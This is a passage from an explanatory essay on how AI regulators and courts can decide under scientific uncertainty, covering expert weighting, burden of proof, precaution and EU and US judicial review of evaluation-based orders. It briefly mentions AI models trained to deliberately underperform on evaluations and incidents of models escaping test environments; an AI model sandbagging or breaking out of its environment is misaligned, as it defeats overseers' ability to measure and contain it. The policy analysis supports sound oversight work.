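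(1 − Sp) × C1 / [(1 − Sp) × C1 + Se × C2] and Sp × C1 / [Sp × C1 + (1 − Se) × C2]

If a test is right 90% of the time for both kinds of model, and C2 is still 20 times C1, these limits are about 0.6% and 31%. Both experts' estimates fall between them, so both should want the test. If the test flags the model, the sceptic's probability rises from 2% to 15.5% and the worried expert's from 30% to 79%. If it clears the model, the sceptic's probability falls to 0.2% and the worried expert's to 4.5%. The experts would still disagree about the danger, but after either result they would be on the same side of the 4.8% threshold.

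The test also has to be worth the delay. For an official who starts at 16%, the expected cost is 0.84 × C1 if they act at once and about 0.40 × C1 if they follow the test result. The test is therefore worthwhile if running it and waiting for the result cost less than about 0.44 × C1 in total. This assumes that nobody is exposed to the model in the meantime. If the model is already on sale, the official could require safeguards until the result arrives.

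The 90% is the weakest part of this calculation, because AI evaluators rarely know how often their tests miss a dangerous model. They also have no agreed cases of loss of control to check their tests against.

### Scoring the experts

An official who simply averages two experts' opinions assumes that both are equally good at judging probabilities. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting such judgements carefully, and one of them, Roger Cooke's "Classical Model", tests this assumption. Scientists relied on it during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. The organisers ask each expert questions from the expert's field to which the organisers already know the answers. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

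If an expert answers 20 such questions, about two of the true values should fall outside the ranges. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose results match the expected pattern exactly scores 1. If six true values fall outside, three on each side, and the other 14 split evenly around the middle estimates, the score is about 0.10. With ten outside, it is about 0.0001. To get the expert's weight, the organisers multiply this score by a second one that is higher for narrower ranges.

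Suppose the sceptic has a perfect calibration score, the worried expert scores 0.10, and their ranges are equally narrow. The worried expert's weight is then 0.10/1.10, or about 9.1%, and the weighted average is about 4.5%, just below the threshold. Four extra misses on calibration questions about another subject would therefore lead the official to stop requiring safeguards.

There is good evidence that, in general, the weights do better than equal averages. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison in which they did better in 44 of 45 studies, but notes that the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, avoided this by setting the weights on 80% of the questions and judging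 them on the rest. The weighted combination did better than the equal average in 42 of 49 studies, which involved 530 experts. This was mainly because it gave narrower ranges, and its calibration was slightly worse. Cooke invented the method, and the comparison used the method's own scoring formula, so an independent measure of success would be more convincing.

The weights for a particular panel are less reliable. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites critics who consider ten questions too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts would take 1,546 judgements.

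Related questions make this worse. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated well-calibrated experts who answered questions with a common cause. The standard test should wrongly reject 5% of such experts, but it rejected up to 68%. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a very long list provides no more information than about 15 independent questions.

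An AI panel would probably have this problem. If the organisers asked experts to predict next year's best scores on 20 benchmarks, one unexpected advance could raise all 20, and a careful expert would miss most of them. An expert who predicts benchmark scores well may also know little about how criminals choose their tools. A regulator could average the experts' estimates with and without the weights, and seek more evidence if the two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

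Asking for ranges is useful even if the regulator never scores the experts. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle estimates averaged 533, but the true number was 200. Combining the experts' full ranges and taking the middle of the combined distribution gave a figure close to 200. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) uses simulations to show that if a few forecasts are wildly wrong, an average of single estimates may not stabilize as more are added.

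### Making opponents work together, or argue in public

Scoring experts does little to explain why they disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design a study together and write down beforehand what each possible result would mean. The sceptic and the worried expert mainly need to settle how often the test misses a dangerous model. If both believed the test caught 90% of dangerous models, both would accept the official's decision after a clear result. If the worried expert thought it caught only 70%, a clear result would lower their estimate only from 30% to 12.5%, and they would still want safeguards.

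It is much easier to debate how to measure something before anyone knows the result. METR and Anthropic disagreed about the pace of AI research partly because they had not agreed in advance how to measure it. Opponents may still spend months negotiating the design, and those who agree to take part may be more moderate than the rest. They may also settle for a test that both sides accept because it couldn't change either side's mind. To guard against this, a regulator could ask both experts beforehand what probability they would assign after each possible result. If no result would move either expert's probability across the threshold, the study can't affect the decision.

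The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more public procedure, the "science court". Scientists would argue each side of a disputed factual question and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from other fields. The panel would rule on the facts and leave policy to elected officials. Cross-examination could expose a weak assumption buried in a written report. But the science court remained a proposal, so it lacks a record of results like that of Cooke's method.

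An adversarial hearing would probably struggle with a case like the dioxin slides. The judges could not rule on the number of tumours without deciding how to treat the borderline growths, and that choice depends partly on which error is worse. They could report how the count changes under each choice, but that would give the official a range instead of a verdict. The hearing may also favour a scientist who argues well over one who is right.

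### Reviewing a method before anyone relies on it

Forensic scientists have had to defend their methods as well as their conclusions in individual cases. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points to "scientific foundation reviews", which assess the evidence for a forensic method, what it can and cannot do, and the conditions that affect it. For example, if examiners say they can tell whether two marks came from the same tool, reviewers would look for studies in which the researchers already knew whether they did and counted the examiners' mistakes.

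AI regulators could commission such a review of a method that several companies use, for example reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. The reviewers would look for experiments in which researchers trained models to underperform, and report how many of those models the method caught. Regulators could then use the same review in decisions about many models.

For many AI tests, a review would most likely find little evidence on whether they are valid, because nobody has done the necessary experiments. That finding would still be useful, because a company could no longer present the method as established. The review would also need an expiry date, as an accepted test would.

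A sound method can still fail if evaluators apply it carelessly, so Kalkar and colleagues also recommend testing the evaluators, if possible by mixing cases with known answers into their ordinary work without telling them which ones. For example, an evaluator might receive ten models in a year, one of them with a planted ability.

### Arguing for each claim

Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", a document in which an institution states each claim that supports a decision and gives the evidence for it. They designed it for AI systems that make claims about people, such as job applicants, but a regulator could adapt it for advanced models. A company would have to define its claim, show that its tests measure what the claim is about, examine what could undermine the result, explain why the evidence applies to real use, and say what would make it reconsider. It would also name the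 people responsible for answering challenges.

The proposal is more useful than a general demand for rigour because it attaches a consequence to each possible finding.

| Finding | Consequence under the proposal | Example for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "The model is safe" |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or withhold reliance | "Novices cannot make a virus with its help", based on a quiz |
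| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with monitoring | Access for vetted laboratories |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend reliance and reconsider past decisions | A later trial finds that novices succeed |

The permitted use in the third row works much like the FDA's context of use. Mukundan and colleagues also advise assessors not to let strengths in other areas offset a serious weakness. For example, a company with excellent evidence on internal validity and none on external validity should not receive a moderate overall score.

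A company could meet the formal requirements of this proposal without serving its purpose, for example by writing 200 polished pages about minor claims and two vague ones about the claim that matters. Mukundan and colleagues concede that a completed template provides no assurance by itself, and want researchers to check whether different assessors reach consistent conclusions. They recommend that, where possible, the standard of evidence be set before testing, so that a company cannot lower it after seeing the result. A regulator could also choose the main claims itself, rather than let the company pick ones it can easily support.

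Setting the standard of evidence is still a value judgement. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the same action would be justified under each explanation that fits the evidence. In the earlier example, an official can act without deciding which expert is right if they think a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless safeguard, but not if they think it is 20 times as bad.

### Independent verification organisations

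A Validity Case needs a competent reader who does not work for the company. Several American states are creating a role for independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 that lets these bodies obtain an official designation, though no company has to use them. Connecticut has begun a pilot with up to five organisations. Illinois will require the largest developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028.

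California asks applicants to show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". A documented method can still be a bad one, for example if it tests the wrong ability. Kalkar and colleagues want to also require methods to be valid. Research bodies would test the methods, the verification organisation would justify its choice of method for the question at hand, and the body that grants designations would inspect that justification. An organisation would have to disclose when no validated method exists. Its designation would cover only certain kinds of work, so an organisation with expertise in classroom tutors could not automatically assess hacking ability.

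These requirements can't take full effect yet because the institutions that would validate the methods and certify the evaluators don't exist. Kalkar and colleagues propose that officials start with what they can check now, such as expertise and record-keeping, and require validated methods as they become available. However, people could mistake an early designation for a guarantee. A company could advertise that a state-approved organisation had verified its model, even though the state had approved only the organisation's staff and paperwork.

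The way evaluators are paid is another likely cause of failure. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator. Evaluators would then have no financial reason to be lenient towards a particular customer. The fund would not address what they call a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers share friends and assumptions. Assigning work at random among like-minded evaluators would preserve that monoculture.

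A company could also withhold the evidence that would count against it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that "insufficient evidence" should be an accepted finding, so that the company cannot use missing records to get a favourable report. All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluation organisations could benefit from this market. That is a reason for caution about how much verification they recommend, but not about their warnings, because heeding most of them would make evaluators' work harder.

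### Who has to prove what

When a regulator finds the evidence insufficient, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the company bears it, the regulator requires safeguards until the company shows that the model is safe enough. If the regulator bears it, the company can go ahead until the regulator shows that the model is dangerous.

The difference is large when a test has few tasks. Suppose again that models need safeguards if they can pass 70% of a certain kind of task, and that whoever bears the burden of proof must meet it with a 95% confidence interval from 100 tasks. A company would need a score of 61 or lower to show that its model is below the limit, and a regulator would need a score of 79 or higher to show that it is above.

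| Model's true pass rate | Burden on the company | Burden on the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 62% (harmless by this rule) | Needless safeguards slightly more than half the time | Needless safeguards almost never |
| 75% (dangerous by this rule) | Danger missed almost never | Danger missed about four times in five |

With 1,000 tasks, either arrangement would give the right answer for both models more than 90% of the time. The party that bears the burden of proof therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test, while the other party has a reason to accept a small one.

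One reason to put the burden of proof on companies is that they have the models, the records and most of the skilled staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite an economic argument that people who do something risky usually know more about the risks, but may invest too little in understanding them. If the regulator bears the burden, a company can benefit from not knowing the risks of its own models.

Putting the burden of proof on the company has limits. Nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm, so a company can meet its burden only if the regulator says in advance what evidence would be enough. A large company can also afford 1,000 expert-level tasks more easily than a small one, so a strict burden could protect the companies that are already ahead. The company also designs the evidence it submits, so the regulator still needs to be able to check it.

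The EU divides the burden of proof. Companies have to justify releasing a model, but the Commission has to substantiate its concern before it can order safeguards. A draft bill that Anthropic floated to the US Congress would put far more of the burden on the government. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it suggests that the government act only if an evaluation finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Rudner's argument supports the opposite approach, in which officials need less evidence of danger before acting when the possible harm is worse.

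### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle extends this argument to cases where scientists cannot give a reliable probability. Its mild form holds that uncertainty does not justify postponing protection against serious harm. The threshold rule is already consistent with this, since an official who follows it may act on a probability of 5%. Toxicologists' uncertainty factors are another mild form, with the amount of caution fixed in advance.

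A strong version requires the regulator to prevent the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. This resembles the "minimax" rule in statistics, which is to choose the action whose worst result is least bad. If C2 is 20 times C1, the worst result of acting is C1 and the worst result of not acting is 20 × C1, so the official always acts, even if the chance of danger is one in a million. Jeffrey called this rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because it treats nature as an opponent who wants to cause as much harm as possible.

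Critics add that precautions have dangers too. If a model could speed up work on a vaccine, withholding it might also lead to deaths. An official who considers only the worst outcome would then see a possible catastrophe in either choice, and the strong principle would forbid both releasing the model and withholding it. Supporters can reply that inventing a probability for a new kind of risk may be worse than having none, because a figure like 2% looks like a measurement when it may be little more than a guess.

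Jeffrey accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when. For AI, it seems reasonable to require that the harm be irreversible and that the precaution impose little burden and be easy to lift. Publishing a model's weights meets the first condition, whereas a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. Postponing publication for three months often meets the second.

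An official can account for this difference and still use the threshold rule. Suppose a missed danger would be 10 times as bad as needless caution if the company hosts the model, and 50 times as bad if it publishes the weights. The thresholds are then about 9% and 2%. If the best available estimate is a 5% chance of danger, the official could allow the hosted version and postpone publication of the weights until another test is finished.

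## What happens when the decision is challenged in court?

If a company has to hold back a model because an official sees a 5% chance of danger, it can ask a court to overturn the decision. Judges normally ask whether the regulator considered the relevant evidence and gave reasons that support its conclusion, not whether 5% was the right figure. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the regulator was right about the danger.

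There appears to be no court case yet about evaluation evidence under the EU AI Act. In early December 2026 the European Commission was reportedly still preparing its first formal investigations. The best guidance comes from older disputes about antibiotics, a white pigment, nuclear waste and home insulation.

### Manifest error in EU law

EU judges may not replace a regulator's assessment of complex scientific facts with their own. They can overturn a decision for a "manifest error of assessment", a misuse of powers or a clear breach of the limits of the regulator's discretion. The regulator must also be able to show that it took all relevant factors into account.

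The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux notes that some grounds for overturning a decision, such as procedural mistakes and missing reasons, cause little controversy. Judges come closer to assessing the science themselves when they look for methodological errors in how the regulator handled its data, and closest when they decide that the evidence cannot support the regulator's conclusion.

### Departing from a scientific committee

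In December 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. Doctors used the same drugs to treat infections. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and the resistance would spread to people. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, challenged the ban.

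The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had not supported a ban, concluding that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the drug. The committee wrote that a full risk assessment would need figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then submitted a new study of live rats, and the committee replied only that the study added nothing new.

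The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban in September 2002 in *Pfizer Animal Health*. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the court treated the committee as an adviser whose opinion the Council could reject. But the Council had to give reasons for disagreeing that were "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council met this standard partly by using material from the committee's opinion.

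The committee's short reply about the rat study did not count as a scientific opinion because it contained no reasons. Normally a regulator needs such an opinion before it bans an additive on complex scientific grounds. The court made an exception because the Council already had the committee's earlier analysis, the Danish data and Pfizer's comments.

Pfizer also argued that doctors in Denmark had treated such infections successfully. The court answered that resistance is almost irreversible, so the Council could act early to keep as many antibiotics effective as possible. A regulator does not have to prove that a risk is real or wait for more research, but it cannot act on "mere conjecture".

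The same court, the Court of First Instance, was less tolerant when a regulator changed its mind without new evidence. It annulled decisions the Commission had made in 2000 about appetite suppressants. The Commission had relied on exactly the same data as for its 1996 decision, and its view of the acceptable risk had not changed.

### The density of titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment found in paint, toys and medicines. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed cause of cancer when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee preferred a weaker category, "suspected" carcinogen, and adopted its opinion by consensus in September 2017 (*CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission*, General Court, 2022). In October 2019 the Commission adopted the weaker classification for powders in which at least 1% of the particles were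 no more than 10 micrometres across. Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued.

The decisive evidence was the Heinrich study, in which rats that breathed in very fine titanium dioxide developed lung tumours. According to DLA Piper's *EU court annuls regulation on titanium dioxide*, the French authority had itself considered the study unreliable, partly because the researchers had tested only one dose, which was excessive.

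The size of the dose matters because a rat can inhale more dust than its lungs can clear. The overload may then cause tumours whatever the dust is made of. The committee therefore had to check that the overload in the study was not excessive, which depends on how much space the dust took up:

volume = mass ÷ density

The committee used the density of separate particles. But very fine particles tend to clump together, and a clump is less dense than the particles in it. To use invented figures, suppose a rat's lungs contain 12 mg of dust and more than 4 mm³ counts as excessive. At a density of 4 mg per mm³, the dust fills 3 mm³ and the study is acceptable. If clumping halves the density, the same dust fills 6 mm³ and the study is unacceptable.

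The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. According to its press release, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the committee had ignored the clumping, which made its finding of an acceptable overload "implausible". The Commission had made the same manifest error by relying on the committee. The court also held that a substance can be classified as a carcinogen only if it causes cancer through its intrinsic properties, whereas the danger here came from the amount and size of the particles.

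France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, thought the General Court had annulled the classification because it disagreed with how the authorities had assessed the evidence. On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice agreed that the General Court had exceeded its role. The Court of Justice's press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), states that choosing the appropriate density required a scientific assessment, which was not the General Court's job.

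The classification was still annulled because the committee had not examined whether clumping affected the overload calculation. The Court of Justice accepted that one study can be decisive in an assessment of all the evidence. It did not rule on the argument about intrinsic properties.

After this judgment, a committee could probably still use the density of separate particles if it explained why clumping made no difference. The campaign group foodwatch calls the ruling contradictory in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* and fears it will encourage more challenges from industry. Bailleux also doubts the distinction, because judges must make a scientific judgement that clumping is relevant before they can fault a committee for ignoring it.

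Bailleux nevertheless approves of judges examining such mistakes and wants them to admit that they are reviewing the science. Bailleux would treat an error as manifest if it defies logic or departs from mainstream scientific opinion, and would have judges leave genuine controversies to the agencies. That test would protect an AI regulator in many disputes about evaluations, since there is often no mainstream opinion. A company would have a better chance of winning if it could show that the regulator had overlooked something.

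The litigation did not settle whether the pigment causes cancer in people. RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, reported three months after the final judgment that scientists were still debating whether the effect seen in rats might also occur in humans. By then, just over six years had passed since the Commission adopted the classification, which is longer than most AI models stay on the market.

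### Four American cases

American judges also avoid choosing between experts, but how strictly they review a decision depends partly on the statute. Under the usual standard, they set aside a decision that is "arbitrary or capricious".

The Supreme Court applied this standard in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would never leak from a sealed underground store, though it admitted that this assumption was uncertain. An appeals court rejected the rule because it stopped the boards from considering that uncertainty when they licensed a power plant. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none.

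The NRC had openly discussed how the assumption might fail, for instance if water entered the store. It used the assumption only to estimate the environmental effects of licensing a plant, not to choose a site for the waste. It also offset its optimism about sealed waste by making the pessimistic assumption that all radioactive gases would escape before the store was closed. The Court added that judges should generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science".

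Two NRC commissioners had written separately that they were dissatisfied with the assumption, although they stressed that its purpose was limited and that the estimates overall were cautious. The Court cited their views when explaining why the rule was reasonable. Published dissent therefore does not necessarily weaken a decision in court, which is another reason to let the EU's Scientific Panel record dissent.

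The Court had been more demanding in a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces. The leading opinion held that OSHA, the workplace safety agency, had to find that existing exposure posed a significant risk before it could impose a stricter limit. The agency had to show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not".

An agency can still use cautious assumptions to make that showing. Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* summarises a later case about ethylene oxide, in which a court held that OSHA did not have to prove every assumption in its risk model. OSHA could use assumptions that erred towards overprotection if reputable scientific thought supported them.

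*Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) shows what can happen when an agency draws a precise figure from weak data. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had banned a foam insulation that gives off formaldehyde. Its computer model used measurements from 1,164 insulated homes and the results of a study in which rats developed nasal cancer. The model estimated that spending 16 hours a day in an insulated home for nine years would raise a person's risk of cancer by between 0 and 51 in a million.

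The statute required "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than the one in *Baltimore Gas*. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that the CPSC had not met it. Many of the homes were sampled because their occupants had complained about their health, so the sample was a poor guide to the average home. The court accepted that the foam appeared to raise formaldehyde levels appreciably, but found that the measurements were not good enough for an exact estimate of cancer risk.

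Laboratory tests on wall panels had produced a similar range, from 0 to 37 in a million, but the panels had been kept in conditions like those of a home without heating or air conditioning. The court wrote that the "similar results achieved by the two studies validate neither". AI evaluators face the same problem when two flawed tests produce the same score.

The manufacturers also objected that the CPSC's model relied on a single rat study, while 11 studies covering about 10,000 workers had found no significant increase in cancer. The CPSC replied that those studies were small and did not account for how much formaldehyde the workers had inhaled or for how long. The court thought the truth lay somewhere between the two positions, but struck down the ban. The CPSC asked for a rehearing, alleging significant factual and legal errors, and the Fifth Circuit refused in June 1983.

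In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though they still defer to agencies on questions of fact, and Congress can give an agency discretion. If an American statute were unclear about whether it covered tests of unreleased models, a court would settle that question itself, but it would defer more to the agency on whether 100 tasks were enough for a test.

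### A hypothetical order from the AI Office

No court has reviewed an AI Office order based on a disputed evaluation, so we have to infer from these cases how judges would treat one. Suppose again that a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes 70% of certain tasks, and reports that its new model passed 62 out of 100. The Office's experts repeat the tasks with better tools, and the model passes 72. The Office orders safeguards under Article 93 of the AI Act, and the company asks the General Court to annul the order.

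The company might argue that the result is too uncertain. The 95% interval for 72 passes runs from about 63% to 80%, so the true rate could be below 70%. *Pfizer* suggests that this argument would not defeat the order, because a regulator does not need conclusive evidence. The Office would still have to explain why a pass rate above 70% indicates a real danger. It could point out that the company chose that limit itself, though this would be a weak answer if the company did so out of caution.

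A better argument for the company would be that the Office had overlooked a fault in the test. Suppose an agent that does nothing can pass eight of the 100 tasks, and the model passed all eight. Without them, its score is 64 out of 92, or 69.6%, just below the limit. If the Office's file never mentions the fault, the order could fail for the same reason as the titanium dioxide classification. But if the experts had checked the logs and recorded that the model did the work in all eight tasks, judges would probably accept their decision to count those tasks.

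The Scientific Panel might also have advised against the order, for example because it thought the task results were weak evidence about real attacks. If the *Pfizer* rule applies to the Panel's opinions, the Office could reject the advice only by giving reasons of similar scientific quality. A short note from a manager would not adequately answer a detailed opinion. The Office would have less to answer if the Panel had voted against sending an alert but given no reasons.

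If the Office had accepted the company's score of 62 and later ordered safeguards on the same evidence, the company could also cite the ruling on appetite suppressants. The new test would be a good answer. Without it, the Office would have to explain why it now accepted less risk than before. Unlike the FDA in the Menaflex case, the Office does have an explicit power to reopen a closed case.

The Office might want to keep its tasks secret so that the company cannot train a model on them. But the company could hardly find the eight faulty tasks without seeing them, and it could complain that it had no fair chance to respond. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists the right to be heard and the duty to give reasons among the issues in a recent challenge to the Commission under another EU digital law. To address this, the Office could let a few of the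 company's experts inspect the tasks under a duty of confidentiality.

| Issue | Record that would help the order survive | Gap that could sink it |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the test | Each known fault, with its effect on the score | A fault that could change the result goes unmentioned |
| Contrary expert advice | A scientific answer to each main point | A bare statement that the Office disagrees |
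| Change of position | New data or a new, explained view of acceptable risk | The same data and the same view of risk |
| Choice of tasks | How the experts chose them, and what they represent | A precise risk estimate based on unusual cases |
| Uncertainty | The interval, the assumptions and the limited purpose of the order | A doubtful result presented as certain |

If an American agency had issued the same order, the result would depend heavily on the statute. Under the ordinary standard, *Baltimore Gas* would help an agency that disclosed the weaknesses of its test and imposed safeguards only until a better test was ready. Under a statute like the one in *Gulf South*, judges would look more closely at the test's tasks. Tasks taken from reports of incidents in which models escaped might show that the model can break out of a test environment, but they would be poor evidence of how often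 it would do so in ordinary use.

The benzene test would be harder to meet. Assuming all pass rates are equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), a score of 72 out of 100 gives about a 65% chance that the true rate is above 70%. That is more likely than not, but because a pass rate doesn't measure the risk of harm, the agency would also need evidence that a model with this ability makes a serious attack significantly more likely. Such evidence is often missing.

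An agency that acts on a 5% chance of a pandemic could still try to meet a test that requires "more likely than not". It could reasonably argue that a 5% chance is itself a significant risk, and that it had shown such a chance probably exists. Judges would want to know where the 5% came from, and a calculation from documented assumptions would be easier to defend than an average of a few experts' guesses.

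To avoid the mistake in the titanium dioxide case without answering every objection at length, the AI Office could recalculate the score as if each objection were correct, first alone and then together with the others. It could then answer most objections quickly. An objection that lowers the score from 72% to 71.8% needs only a sentence, while the eight faulty tasks need a full explanation because the order depends on whether they count. If the Office answered everything at length, a company could exploit its small staff by submitting hundreds of objections.
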